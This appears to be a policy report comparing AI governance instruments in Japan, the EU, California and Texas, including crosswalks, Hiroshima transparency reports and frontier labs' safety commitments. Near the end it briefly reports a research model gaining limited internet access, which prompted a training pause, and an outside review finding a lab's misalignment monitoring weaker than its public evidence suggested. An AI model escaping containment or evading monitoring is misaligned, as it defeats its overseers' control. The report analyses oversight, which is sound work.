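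A company's voluntary statements can have legal effect even without these laws. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a materially misleading public claim as a deceptive practice. If a company advertises that outsiders test every model and they don't, it may have broken federal consumer law. A company that publishes nothing avoids this risk, which is one reason cautious companies may publish less than careless ones when publication is voluntary.

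The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In November 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office was still using California's law as a model for comparison.

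| | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (proposed) | Failing to report, or disobeying an order | ¥100 million and a year in prison, unconfirmed |
| EU, general-purpose models | Breaking a duty, refusing information or access, ignoring required measures | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | Failing to publish, report or follow the framework; false statements | $1 million per violation |
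| New York (from 2027) | Failing to publish or report; false statements | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Texas | Prohibited uses of AI | $200,000 per violation that the company can't put right |

These amounts would affect a large laboratory very differently. If more safety testing delayed a release by a month and cost the laboratory $30 million, it would save money by skipping the tests even if it were certain to be fined $628,000 under the Japanese proposal, about 2% of that cost. In the EU, a laboratory with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, so a 5% chance of the maximum fine would cancel the saving. The Japanese proposal would depend much more on orders, public naming and the threat of prison, which an executive can't treat as a business expense.

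### Soft law and the company that refuses

The Japanese government has argued for both soft and hard law. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 say that soft law is quick and flexible, and that it does less harm to innovation. Officials can revise guidelines when the technology changes, whereas a law with penalties has to define precisely what it forbids, which takes time. They add that Japanese companies generally take care to obey the law, so a new rule may lead them to avoid research that it was not meant to stop.

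Guidelines can be changed faster than a statute, but the difference is smaller than it seems. The two ministries revise their guidelines only once or twice a year. The working group on legislation first met on 28 October 2026, and the strategy panel had outlined a bill by 27 November, although still to come are the Diet's debate, the detailed rules and a period for companies to prepare. A statute can also let officials change a technical limit without a new law, as the EU AI Act does with its compute threshold.

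A better argument for soft law may be that it encourages cooperation. Engineers who know that a regulator can't fine them may describe a failure more openly, and a government with little expertise needs that information. Indirect penalties preserve some of this openness, because a laboratory can admit that its filter failed without being punished for the failure. The laboratory may still worry that its report will lead to an order, or that a claimant will use it in court.

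Soft law does not work on a company that refuses to follow it. Suppose ten laboratories sell advanced models in Japan, and nine of them each spend ¥500 million a year on testing because the guidelines recommend it. The tenth spends nothing on testing, so it can charge less. It may also have the most dangerous model, since a company with something to hide has more reason to refuse. In that case, 90 per cent compliance would leave most of the risk in place, and the other nine would have a growing reason to stop testing.

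Hard law is also difficult to enforce against some providers that refuse to comply. A foreign laboratory with no office or assets in Japan could ignore a fine, and the study group's only suggestion was to work through a local branch or representative where one exists. Nobody can send an order to an unknown developer of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. Penalties would work best on large companies with customers and staff in Japan, many of which already answer the government's letters.

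In February 2025 AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 proposed regulating by law only where voluntary efforts can't be expected to deal with the problem, which is a sensible test. The record of Article 16 meets that test for a duty to answer official questions, because the government asked and some companies didn't cooperate. It is weaker support for a duty to take safety measures, since a company can refuse to fill in a questionnaire and still test its models well. The case for that duty depends on how grave the harm could be. With biological weapons, the first proof that voluntary efforts had failed might be an attack, which is a reason for a government not to wait for proof.

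Public opinion also favours legislation. In an international survey that the study group cites, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules were enough to use AI safely, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But people who want AI regulated may be thinking of fraud or privacy rather than the few grave risks in the bill, and the working group proposes to keep relying on existing laws and guidelines for fraud and privacy.

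## Whether one set of policies can satisfy all four

A company that sells AI in Tokyo, Paris and Texas would rather write one set of policies than four. Whether it can depends on what counts as "equivalent", a word that people use in three senses:

- Overlap: two instruments cover the same topics, such as bias testing.
- Accepted evidence: an auditor, regulator or customer working under one instrument accepts a document that the company wrote for another.
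- Legal recognition: the law treats compliance with one instrument as compliance with another.

Japan and the EU both want companies to look for unfair bias, but a French authority might reject a bias test that used only Japanese applicants. Even if it accepted the test, following the Japanese guidelines wouldn't count as obeying the EU AI Act.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry tell businesses that work across borders to obey local laws. They note that the applicable law can depend on where a business operates, where its customers are and where the training servers are.

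### The official crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one document to the parts of another. Japan's AI Safety Institute provided two that compare the *AI Guidelines for Business* with the NIST framework, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. The first, dated April 2024, covers terminology, and the second, dated September 2024, covers concepts. AISI Japan (2024) said in a presentation that they were meant to confirm how the guidelines and the framework relate.

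NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, the comparison of concepts, starts from 39 topics in the NIST Playbook. The Playbook already linked each topic to NIST subcategories, and Japan identified the matching sections of its guidelines. For 33 of the topics, the entry on similarities and differences is "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means that no *major* conceptual differences were found, not that none exist.

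The other six topics are adversarial attacks, deployment, decommissioning, diversity, pre-trained models and drift (a change in a system's performance over time). Most of the differences are in emphasis. On decommissioning, for example, NIST stresses mechanisms and responsibilities for switching a system off safely, and Japan what to tell stakeholders afterwards. A company withdrawing a hiring tool could easily do both.

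The 33 topics for which the crosswalk notes no difference deserve more suspicion. Under "Governance", it puts the fifth Hiroshima principle beside all 19 of NIST's Govern subcategories and notes no differences. But the principle calls on companies to disclose their governance policies, and NIST doesn't. A compliance officer who relied on this row would miss the difference that matters most when deciding what to publish. The row on adversarial attacks instead overstates a difference. It lists only NIST as emphasising red-teaming, although the Hiroshima Code also covers it.

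Because the topics all come from NIST, they can omit concerns found only in the Japanese guidelines. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, on terminology, lists four terms that the NIST framework doesn't define: "human-centric", "education/literacy", "ensuring fair competition" and "innovation". The Japanese guidelines don't define resilience, explainability or privacy. The two documents also define some shared terms differently. NIST defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, while the Japanese guidelines define it as one that works satisfactorily for its requirements. A hiring tool that did well in a single day of testing might meet the Japanese definition but not NIST's.

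Both crosswalks cover the April 2024 guidelines, so they predate Version 1.2, in which the ministries softened their advice to developers of advanced systems.

Microsoft supplied the crosswalk between the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 that appears on NIST's website. NIST staff check submitted crosswalks against a few conditions, but NIST says that listing one doesn't imply endorsement of the other document, or that either document fully covers the other.

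Microsoft's table on NIST's site lists the matching clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 for each NIST subcategory, without comments on how good the match is. It maps only from NIST to ISO, so a company that follows NIST can't use it to find out what else the ISO standard requires. The table also has some errors, such as labeling item B.2.2 "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another, so users should check the references against the published standard.

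Many of the matches are to Annex B, which contains guidance. For instance, NIST's subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias matches only the guidance on assessing impacts on individuals and society. A certificate therefore doesn't prove that the company measured bias the way NIST intends.

Joining the two crosswalks to link Japan's guidance to ISO/IEC 42001 can lose some of the guidance's requests. One crosswalk pairs the fifth Hiroshima principle with Govern 1.4, on transparent risk-management policies. The other matches Govern 1.4 to the ISO clauses on assessing and treating risk. None of those clauses covers disclosing a policy outside the organization, so the principle's request for disclosure is lost.

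NIST lists no crosswalk to the EU AI Act as adopted. The closest is its own January 2023 illustration, which relates the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the proposed Act and predates the final version by about 17 months.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't satisfy the EU

EU law does give legal recognition to harmonised standards, through the presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission explains that the authority then has the burden of proving that the provider does not comply.

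Following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, has published a European edition, but publication alone doesn't create that presumption. The Commission considers the standard helpful for setting up a management system, but says its goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. An ISO auditor checks whether an organisation runs a sound process for objectives it largely sets itself, while Article 17 of the Act requires the provider to have procedures that keep each high-risk system within the law.

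The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation, and as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A provider can therefore prepare its quality system with some confidence more than a year before Article 17 applies.

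The planned risk management standard, EN 18228, is further behind. It describes how a provider should identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and monitor whether the controls work. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. The German standards body DIN says it isn't intended for managing organisations' own risks. The risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 does cover those risks, so a company can't use its ISO risk register unchanged for EN 18228.

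The draft of EN 18228 also doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk, though it would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk.

The draft went to CEN's members for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026, cover), and the German comment period did not end until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Because Article 17 covers risk management, a provider now has a recognised standard for the quality system as a whole but only a draft for one of its most important parts.

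The first editions of the standards may not last long. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC announced that they would skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the comment stage had a positive outcome, and leave comments from that stage for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Transparency also matters because the standards determine who has to prove what. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

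The standards now in development concern high-risk systems. They create no presumption for general-purpose models, whose providers have the code of practice instead.

### One company in three markets

Suppose a company trains a leading language model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It sells access to the model, and sells employers in Tokyo, Paris and Texas a tool that uses it to rank job applicants. The company has signed the EU's code of practice, and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the whole business. It follows NIST's documents in Texas, partly because doing so can support a legal defence there.

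In the table, "required" includes legal duties, the commitments in the code and the conditions of the certificate. "Expected" means recommended. "Absent" means the instrument doesn't call for a separate document of this kind.

| Document | Japanese guidelines | EU AI Act and code | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy | Expected; the public | Required for the tool from December 2027; staff, authorities on request | Expected; staff | Required; staff, outsiders "as appropriate" |
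| Risk-management policy | Expected; the public | Required for the tool from December 2027; staff, authorities on request | Expected; staff | Required as a documented process; staff, auditor |
| Safety framework | Absent; the two policies above can cover it | Required by the code; AI Office, sometimes the public in summary | Absent | Absent |
| Model report | Expected for significant releases; the public | Required by the code; AI Office, sometimes the public in summary | Expected as test records; staff | Expected as technical documentation; readers the company chooses |
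| Impact assessment | Expected within the release report; the public | Absent for the company; risks to rights go in its risk file, which authorities can request | Expected; staff, some communication to outsiders | Required; staff, auditor, others if the company chooses |
| Incident report | Expected; other organisations, governments and the public | Required; AI Office for the model, national authorities for the tool from December 2027 | Expected; affected communities | Expected; users |

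The company's customers may have to write their own documents. A public employer in Paris, for instance, will need a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses the tool.

### What the company can reuse

The list of who is responsible for what is the easiest part to share. Under the EU code, a provider must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of these provisions, includes a detailed checklist for doing so. The company could give oversight to a board committee, ownership to the head of model development, support and monitoring to the chief risk officer, and assurance to the internal auditor. If the company extended this list to cover the hiring tool, it could use the list in its Japanese governance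 policy, its Article 17 file, its NIST records and its ISO management system.

The company can also use much of the same evidence across the frameworks, such as test logs, records of training data and the minutes of release decisions. Reusing policies works best when the company starts with the most detailed version. For example, if it writes the EU safety framework first, with risk tiers and test limits, it can remove sensitive details and publish the rest for readers in Japan.

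Test results for the hiring tool are harder to reuse from one market to another. Suppose the company tests the tool on 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men in each market, and allows it to reject women at most 1.25 times as often as men.

| Market | Women rejected | Men rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Paris | 120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Texas | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |
| All three | 280 | 240 | 1.17 |

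An international report that gave only the combined ratio of 1.17 would show a pass even though the tool fails in Paris. The company can use one test method everywhere, but it needs separate results for each market.

The company also cannot reuse its decision that a risk is acceptable. Under the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, that decision depends largely on the company's own criteria, but under the EU AI Act an authority can disagree. The same risk could therefore be acceptable under the first two and unacceptable under the Act, even if everyone applied the rules correctly.

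Incident reports to different audiences draw on the same facts but go out at different times. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers in Lyon, the company must send the AI Office a first report within two days. The company may not yet know how the criminals did it, and an immediate public account could help others repeat the attack. It may therefore have to inform hospitals, customers and the public later, in stages.

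No instrument in the table forbids what another calls for, so one set of policies can satisfy all four if the company meets the strictest version of each row and publishes what Japan asks it to publish. The company would then have to apply the EU's level of detail and Japan's level of openness everywhere. A company that wanted to do only the minimum in each market would still need several sets.

### How far the interoperability claim holds

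Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the Hiroshima Code with AI rules and policies across the G7 and found "a high degree of interoperability". They argue that interoperable rules for advanced systems would spare companies duplicate compliance costs.

The table shows that the four instruments overlap. Five of its six rows have some counterpart in every column, if the EU's risk file counts as an impact assessment. The sixth, the safety framework, has no counterpart outside the EU. It is harder to show that the same document would be accepted as evidence under all four. No row has the same readers in every column, and none of the crosswalks commits an authority or auditor to accept a document written for another instrument. Following one of the four also doesn't legally count as following another. The presumption of conformity comes from a European standard written for that purpose, and the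 Texan defence concerns Texan law.

How much a company saves on compliance depends mostly on whether evidence prepared for one framework is accepted and legally recognized under another, but the study's findings are mostly about overlap. Japan and the EU both address risk management, for example, but a company may still have to write a separate document for each.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa present interoperability partly as something the G7 still has to build. They concede that the Code's lack of specificity limits its practical use. This vagueness also helps explain the high overlap they found, because almost any serious AI policy is compatible with a request to manage risks "as appropriate". They propose a shared glossary, clearer risk categories, and common formats for transparency and incident reports. Governments could also refer to the Code in their own laws or copy its content into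 them. These steps could produce accepted evidence, and a reference in law could produce legal recognition. Anthropic's suggestion that Japan count Hiroshima reports towards a legal reporting duty would be a small example.

### Arguments over a single international report

A single report would save work. Suppose a full set of documents for one instrument takes 100 working days, of which 70 go on tests and facts that are the same for all four. Four separate sets take 400 days, a shared file of evidence with four local supplements takes 70 + 4 × 30 = 190 days, and a single report takes 100. On these invented figures, the shared file saves 70% as many days as the single report would. The saving would matter most to smaller developers, which can't keep a compliance team in every market.

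A common format would also help readers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard as a possible model. If every laboratory reported its tests under the same headings, a bank could compare two models without first checking whether "reliability" was defined the same way in both reports. It would also be harder for a company to describe a model cautiously to one regulator and optimistically to another.

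But a public report has to leave out details that regulators need, such as how testers got past a model's safeguards. A provider that fears lawsuits in one market could also make the report vaguer for every market.

Governments would also have to agree on the contents, and they would most easily agree on what all of them already request. Based on the table, that would exclude the safety framework, the document that covers catastrophic risks most fully. A shared format could also spread a mistake to every laboratory. If the template had no heading for AI agents that break into other companies' servers, every laboratory could omit the subject and still submit a complete report.

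A single report would also be awkward to update, because the four instruments change at different times. Either every government would have to wait for the others before changing it, or it would soon gain local additions.

A common core with local supplements seems the better aim. The core would contain the facts about the model, the test methods and the results for each market, while the supplements would cover local law, deadlines and confidential details. When the European Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard, the standard comes with an annex that maps the AI Act's legal requirements to the standard's own clauses. A company could attach a similar index to its core report, with one column for each instrument and "not covered" wherever the report doesn't address a requirement. The existing crosswalks would be more useful if they did the same.

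## What companies have published and whether it changed their conduct

Disclosure makes AI safer only if companies publish their policies and follow them, and their systems do less harm as a result. To tell whether disclosure reduced harm, a researcher would need to know how much harm the same systems would have done if the policies had stayed private.

A company can also follow its policy without changing its conduct. For example, a laboratory might promise not to release a model that gives amateurs real help with biological weapons, and then build no model capable of giving such help over the next two years. It would have kept its promise, but it would have released the same models without one. The informative cases are those in which a policy conflicted with something the company wanted to do.

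### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD has run the reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code since February 2025. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) The sections cover finding risks, managing them, transparency reports, governance and incidents, marking AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.

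Most questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are open, but a company can answer just yes or no when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. The question closest to the Code's fifth action, on disclosing policies, is whether and how the organisation communicates its risk management policies to users or the public, and a company could answer "no" and still file a complete report.

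Organisations can take part if they develop, supply or use advanced AI and are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The first participants included OpenAI, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea.

The OECD doesn't check whether companies' answers are true. Its website states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before it publishes them. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD may delist a company whose conduct doesn't match its report, but the rules don't make anyone responsible for checking that conduct, so a journalist,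 a regulator or a former employee would probably have to discover the mismatch.

In March 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry counted 25 reporting organisations, nine of them Japanese. By 30 November, the OECD's list had grown to 60 reports, 17 of them from Japan. Judging by the names, 44 organisations filed these reports, 16 of them twice. Much of the growth came from France, which had ten reports in the second round and none in the first.

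The list does not include Meta, xAI, Mistral AI or any Chinese developer, although the eligibility rules probably exclude Chinese developers. One American entry in each round is unnamed but is almost certainly Google's, because OECD (2025) names Google among the first participants.

The list also allows a small test of whether organisations keep voluntary promises. On 28 May, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework, with simpler questions that differ for developers and users (OECD, 2026). It named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete a report and encouraged them to do so by 1 September. By 30 November, about 20 of the 55 had a new report on the list. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among those that didn't. The September date wasn't a strict deadline, so more reports may follow. But filling in a questionnaire is one of the least demanding commitments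 a company can make, and outsiders can easily see whether it has done so.

Some organisations also fail to update their reports on time. The pilot rules call for a report at least every 12 months, but nine of the first 25 organisations had last reported more than a year earlier.

### NTT and OpenAI compared

OpenAI and the Japanese telecommunications group NTT each published a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025, four days apart. Both companies filed again in October 2026. Their first reports answer the same questions very differently.

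| | NTT | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Unacceptable, high and limited | "High" and "Critical" for a model's capabilities |
| What a level triggers | A ban at the top level; nothing stated for the others | Adequate safeguards before release at "High", and before further development at "Critical" |
| Numerical limits | None given | None given |
| Who is responsible | A group-wide policy, with each service company writing its own rules | Senior leaders review major launches; a board committee oversees risk decisions |
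| Outside testing | Sought for language models that the general public uses | More than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, plus specialist laboratories |
| Test results | Given to customers for some systems | Published in "system cards" for major releases |
| Sources of training data | Not public | Described in general terms |
| Risk policies | On its website | Published "where feasible and appropriate" |

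OpenAI's report is more specific about governance. It states which capability level stops a release and which board committee has oversight. But it doesn't specify what test result would put a model at "High", so a bank that wanted to know would have to look in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy.

NTT's report has less detail on thresholds and more on what the company hadn't yet done. NTT had no reward scheme for people who find vulnerabilities, and it was still planning to publish a transparency report and set up help desks for some systems. Those admissions are useful to customers, but a simple scoring system would count them against NTT.

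NTT's group policy on AI governance, published in June 2024, adopts a risk-based approach and gives legal violations, breaches of contract and social or ethical criticism as examples of risk (NTT, 2024). These are mainly risks to NTT. Someone harmed by a faulty system might instead want to see the company's estimate of the harm to people like them.

Anthropic's report (2025) has very little content of its own, since nearly every answer refers the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website that Anthropic can edit. The answer on risk policies leads through the Hub to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, which Anthropic has since rewritten. A reader who follows the reference later may not find the text that supported the original answer.

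Other companies followed the same pattern as Anthropic. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages and found that a third used links extensively. They observe that companies under heavy public scrutiny are best able to answer in detail, yet may give less detail in their reports and direct readers to documents they manage themselves. The linked documents can be much fuller than any questionnaire, so this isn't always evasion, but it makes the reports slow to compare.

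Of the 24 reports, thirteen described company-wide practice, ten combined that with information on particular models, and one focused on models. Most didn't clearly separate measures already in use from plans, and they rarely included figures such as error rates. Readers can't tell from a statement such as "we red-team our models" whether a company tested for an afternoon or for six months.

### What the participants say they gained

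The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the reports of 20 organisations in September 2025. According to a summary on the OECD's website, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Consumer companies tended to publish model or system cards, while companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Few organisations had adopted watermarks or similar technical marks for AI-generated content.

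In its press release on the analysis, the OECD went further and announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence was the developers' own unverified answers, which show only that they reported taking such steps.

Hersey (2025) noticed in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that many of the companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. NTT's report fits this pattern, since it bases its risk definitions on both the EU AI Act and Japan's guidelines. If the companies' accounts are right, a binding foreign law had already shaped the internal policies of NTT, a Japanese company that was reporting voluntarily.

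Several participants told the OECD that writing the report had clarified who did what inside their organisations and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. Researchers at the University of Tokyo heard much the same when they interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants. In *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, they report that many companies valued the preparation as much as the published result. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, on its *Reporting Framework* page, also presents the exercise as a way to build capacity and coordination within companies.

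These benefits are plausible. For example, a lawyer who has to describe the company's incident procedure may discover that the company doesn't have one. But the accounts come from companies that chose to take part and had a reason to present the effort as worthwhile. Nobody measured their procedures before and after. A company could do this fairly easily, for example by counting its AI systems that had a named risk owner in January and again in December. Bogen and colleagues recommend encouraging companies to explain how their governance has changed over time, and whether the reporting or something else led to the change.

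### Scores for transparency and safety policies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by independent researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores 13 developers on how much they disclose about their flagship models. Its 100 indicators include training data, risk mitigation, model use and effects on society. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

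| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | | 95 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 |
| Average | 58 | 40 |

The fall in the average overstates the change in conduct. The researchers added new indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they raised the standard for several old ones. They also included four companies for the first time, all of which scored in the bottom half. Without xAI and Midjourney, the 2025 average would be about 45.

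Some of the decline is real, however. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to sixth in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

OpenAI's disclosures about training data show how much the result depends on the standard. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained two models on public internet data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers, and scores it 0 on the indicator for explaining how the company acquires data. OpenAI gave the same kind of general description in its Hiroshima report, and the OECD published it without comment.

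Whether a company has filed a Hiroshima report is therefore a poor guide to how open it is. IBM has the highest score in the index's history but doesn't appear on the OECD's list, while OpenAI has filed twice and scored near the bottom of the long-standing group. A high index score also isn't evidence of safety, because a company could earn points by accurately describing a dangerous model.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies' safety practices as well as their openness. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. The frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively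 detailed framework and solid evaluations, but still advised it to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

The timing suggests that legal duties are more effective than voluntary requests at getting companies to publish. It isn't proof, because these companies' models were also becoming more capable, which would have been a reason to write fuller frameworks anyway.

OpenAI now has two frameworks. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the legal one depends on compute thresholds. This arrangement lets a company keep ambitious voluntary rules without making each one a legal commitment, but it could also let the company put its firmest commitments where they are hardest to enforce. A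 customer should ask which document governs a particular release decision.

### Published policies under pressure

Google had publicly committed to releasing documents about its models, but it broke that commitment on timing by releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. British lawmakers challenged the company over the delay, according to Stanford HAI. They could object to the breach because the commitment was public. The eventual release of the documents doesn't show that the criticism sped it up.

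A softer promise, such as Google DeepMind's, is harder to break. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company writes that if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aim[s] to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help safety. Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded this wording and found no framework from the company for reporting serious incidents. If Google DeepMind told no government about such a model, it could say that it had aimed to, or that sharing the information wouldn't have helped.

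In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. These commitments had bound it to stop in certain circumstances, whatever its competitors did. The Future of Life Institute calls the change a "walk-back" and urges Anthropic to reverse it and restore the credibility of its commitments.

One argument for the change is that if a careful laboratory stops while its rivals carry on, the most capable models may soon come from less careful ones. But that was just as true when Anthropic made the commitment. A promise to stop is valuable mainly because it holds when stopping would hurt the company, and a company that can withdraw the promise at that point has only described its current intentions. Publishing the commitment let outsiders see exactly what Anthropic had given up, which they couldn't have done with an internal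 policy, but it didn't prevent the change.

By contrast, there is some evidence of restraint at OpenAI. The company says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't adequately safeguard, "as we have done before" and as the Preparedness Framework requires. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Eleven days without frontier training is a real sacrifice, so the pause is better evidence of restraint than an untested promise. It's less clear that the published policy caused the pause. A company whose model had unexpectedly reached the internet would have had strong reasons to stop and repair its systems anyway, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume.

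The most thorough test of a published claim came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic had concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims their developer didn't intend, was low. In its October 2026 review of that part of the report, METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, but it based that judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

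METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true. Verification therefore depended on access that publication alone doesn't provide. The public report still mattered, because it gave METR a definite claim to examine and let the public compare that claim with METR's findings.

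### Arguments for disclosure

Supporters expect published policies to help buyers compare suppliers. A hospital choosing between two language models could prefer the one whose developer states when it would withdraw a faulty version. Bogen and colleagues list such choices among the framework's potential benefits. They also surveyed people working on AI, mostly with open questions, and received 110 replies. About half of the respondents were familiar with the framework but didn't know it in detail. Hospital buyers are probably less familiar with it than people who answer surveys on AI governance, so few of them are likely to be reading the reports.

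Disclosure also lets critics hold a company accountable by quoting its own words, as they did with Google over Gemini and Anthropic over its pause commitments. Under laws like California's, courts can also get involved. Without such a law, the usual sanction is embarrassment, which a company can choose to accept for a faster release.

Peer pressure might raise standards without any sanction, but so far other companies haven't followed IBM's example. IBM discloses information that no other company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index does, such as enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data. The index concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on its own priorities rather than on incentives across the industry. The gap between scores of 95 and 14 would be hard to explain if peer pressure were strong.

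In a more modest version of the same idea, companies learn from what others publish. A small developer that has never written an incident procedure can copy the outline of a larger company's. This works as long as the descriptions are honest, even if no customer reads them.

### Arguments against it

The most common complaint is that companies write vaguely when their reports will be made public. The reports contain many examples, from unexplained risk levels to promises that begin with "aim to". This is partly because of how the questions were written. Bogen and colleagues note that many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by confirming that it has a privacy policy, without describing any protection. They suggest asking instead how a company ranks its risks, who can escalate a dangerous case, and whether the safety team is independent of the product team.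 Such questions would make evasive answers easier to recognise, though they wouldn't stop a determined company from being vague.

Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to withhold some information, such as a developer's list of data sources, which may be very valuable to a competitor. The OECD tells organisations not to include confidential or proprietary information in their disclosures. This reason is much weaker for governance, because a competitor gains little from learning which executive can stop a release or that the company will accept no more than one successful attack in a hundred. Companies that cite secrecy to withhold such facts should have to explain how a competitor would use them.

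The Anthropic case illustrates a further worry, that companies will rewrite a policy as soon as it constrains them. A voluntary policy still has value, since it can guide hundreds of routine decisions before the company faces one that leads it to change the policy. But a regulator concerned about catastrophic risks cares most about the rare decisions with a lot of money at stake, and voluntary policies are least reliable for those. Requiring companies to announce changes in advance would help, because critics could respond before the company acted under the new rule.

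Scoring the reports could reduce vagueness but might discourage candour. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected. They feared that rankings would deter companies from taking part and reward them for appearing to perform well. NTT's admissions show that this fear has some basis. But companies also have an interest in not being ranked, and a system that gives everyone equal credit for taking part gives them little reason to improve. Scorers could address both concerns by giving points when a company clearly states a gap and a date for closing it, and none for general assurances.

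### Whether harm fell

The Hiroshima reports describe procedures, the transparency index counts disclosures, and the Future of Life Institute grades practices, but none of these studies measures harm. A company could do better on all three in a year when its systems injured more people, for instance because it had ten times as many users.

Incident counts wouldn't show whether publishing changed conduct either, because careful companies detect a larger share of their incidents. In a hypothetical example, developers that publish their policies have 50 serious incidents in a year and detect 60% of them, so they report 30. A similar group that publishes nothing has 100 incidents, detects 10% and reports 10. The safer group would appear to have three times as many incidents as the other.

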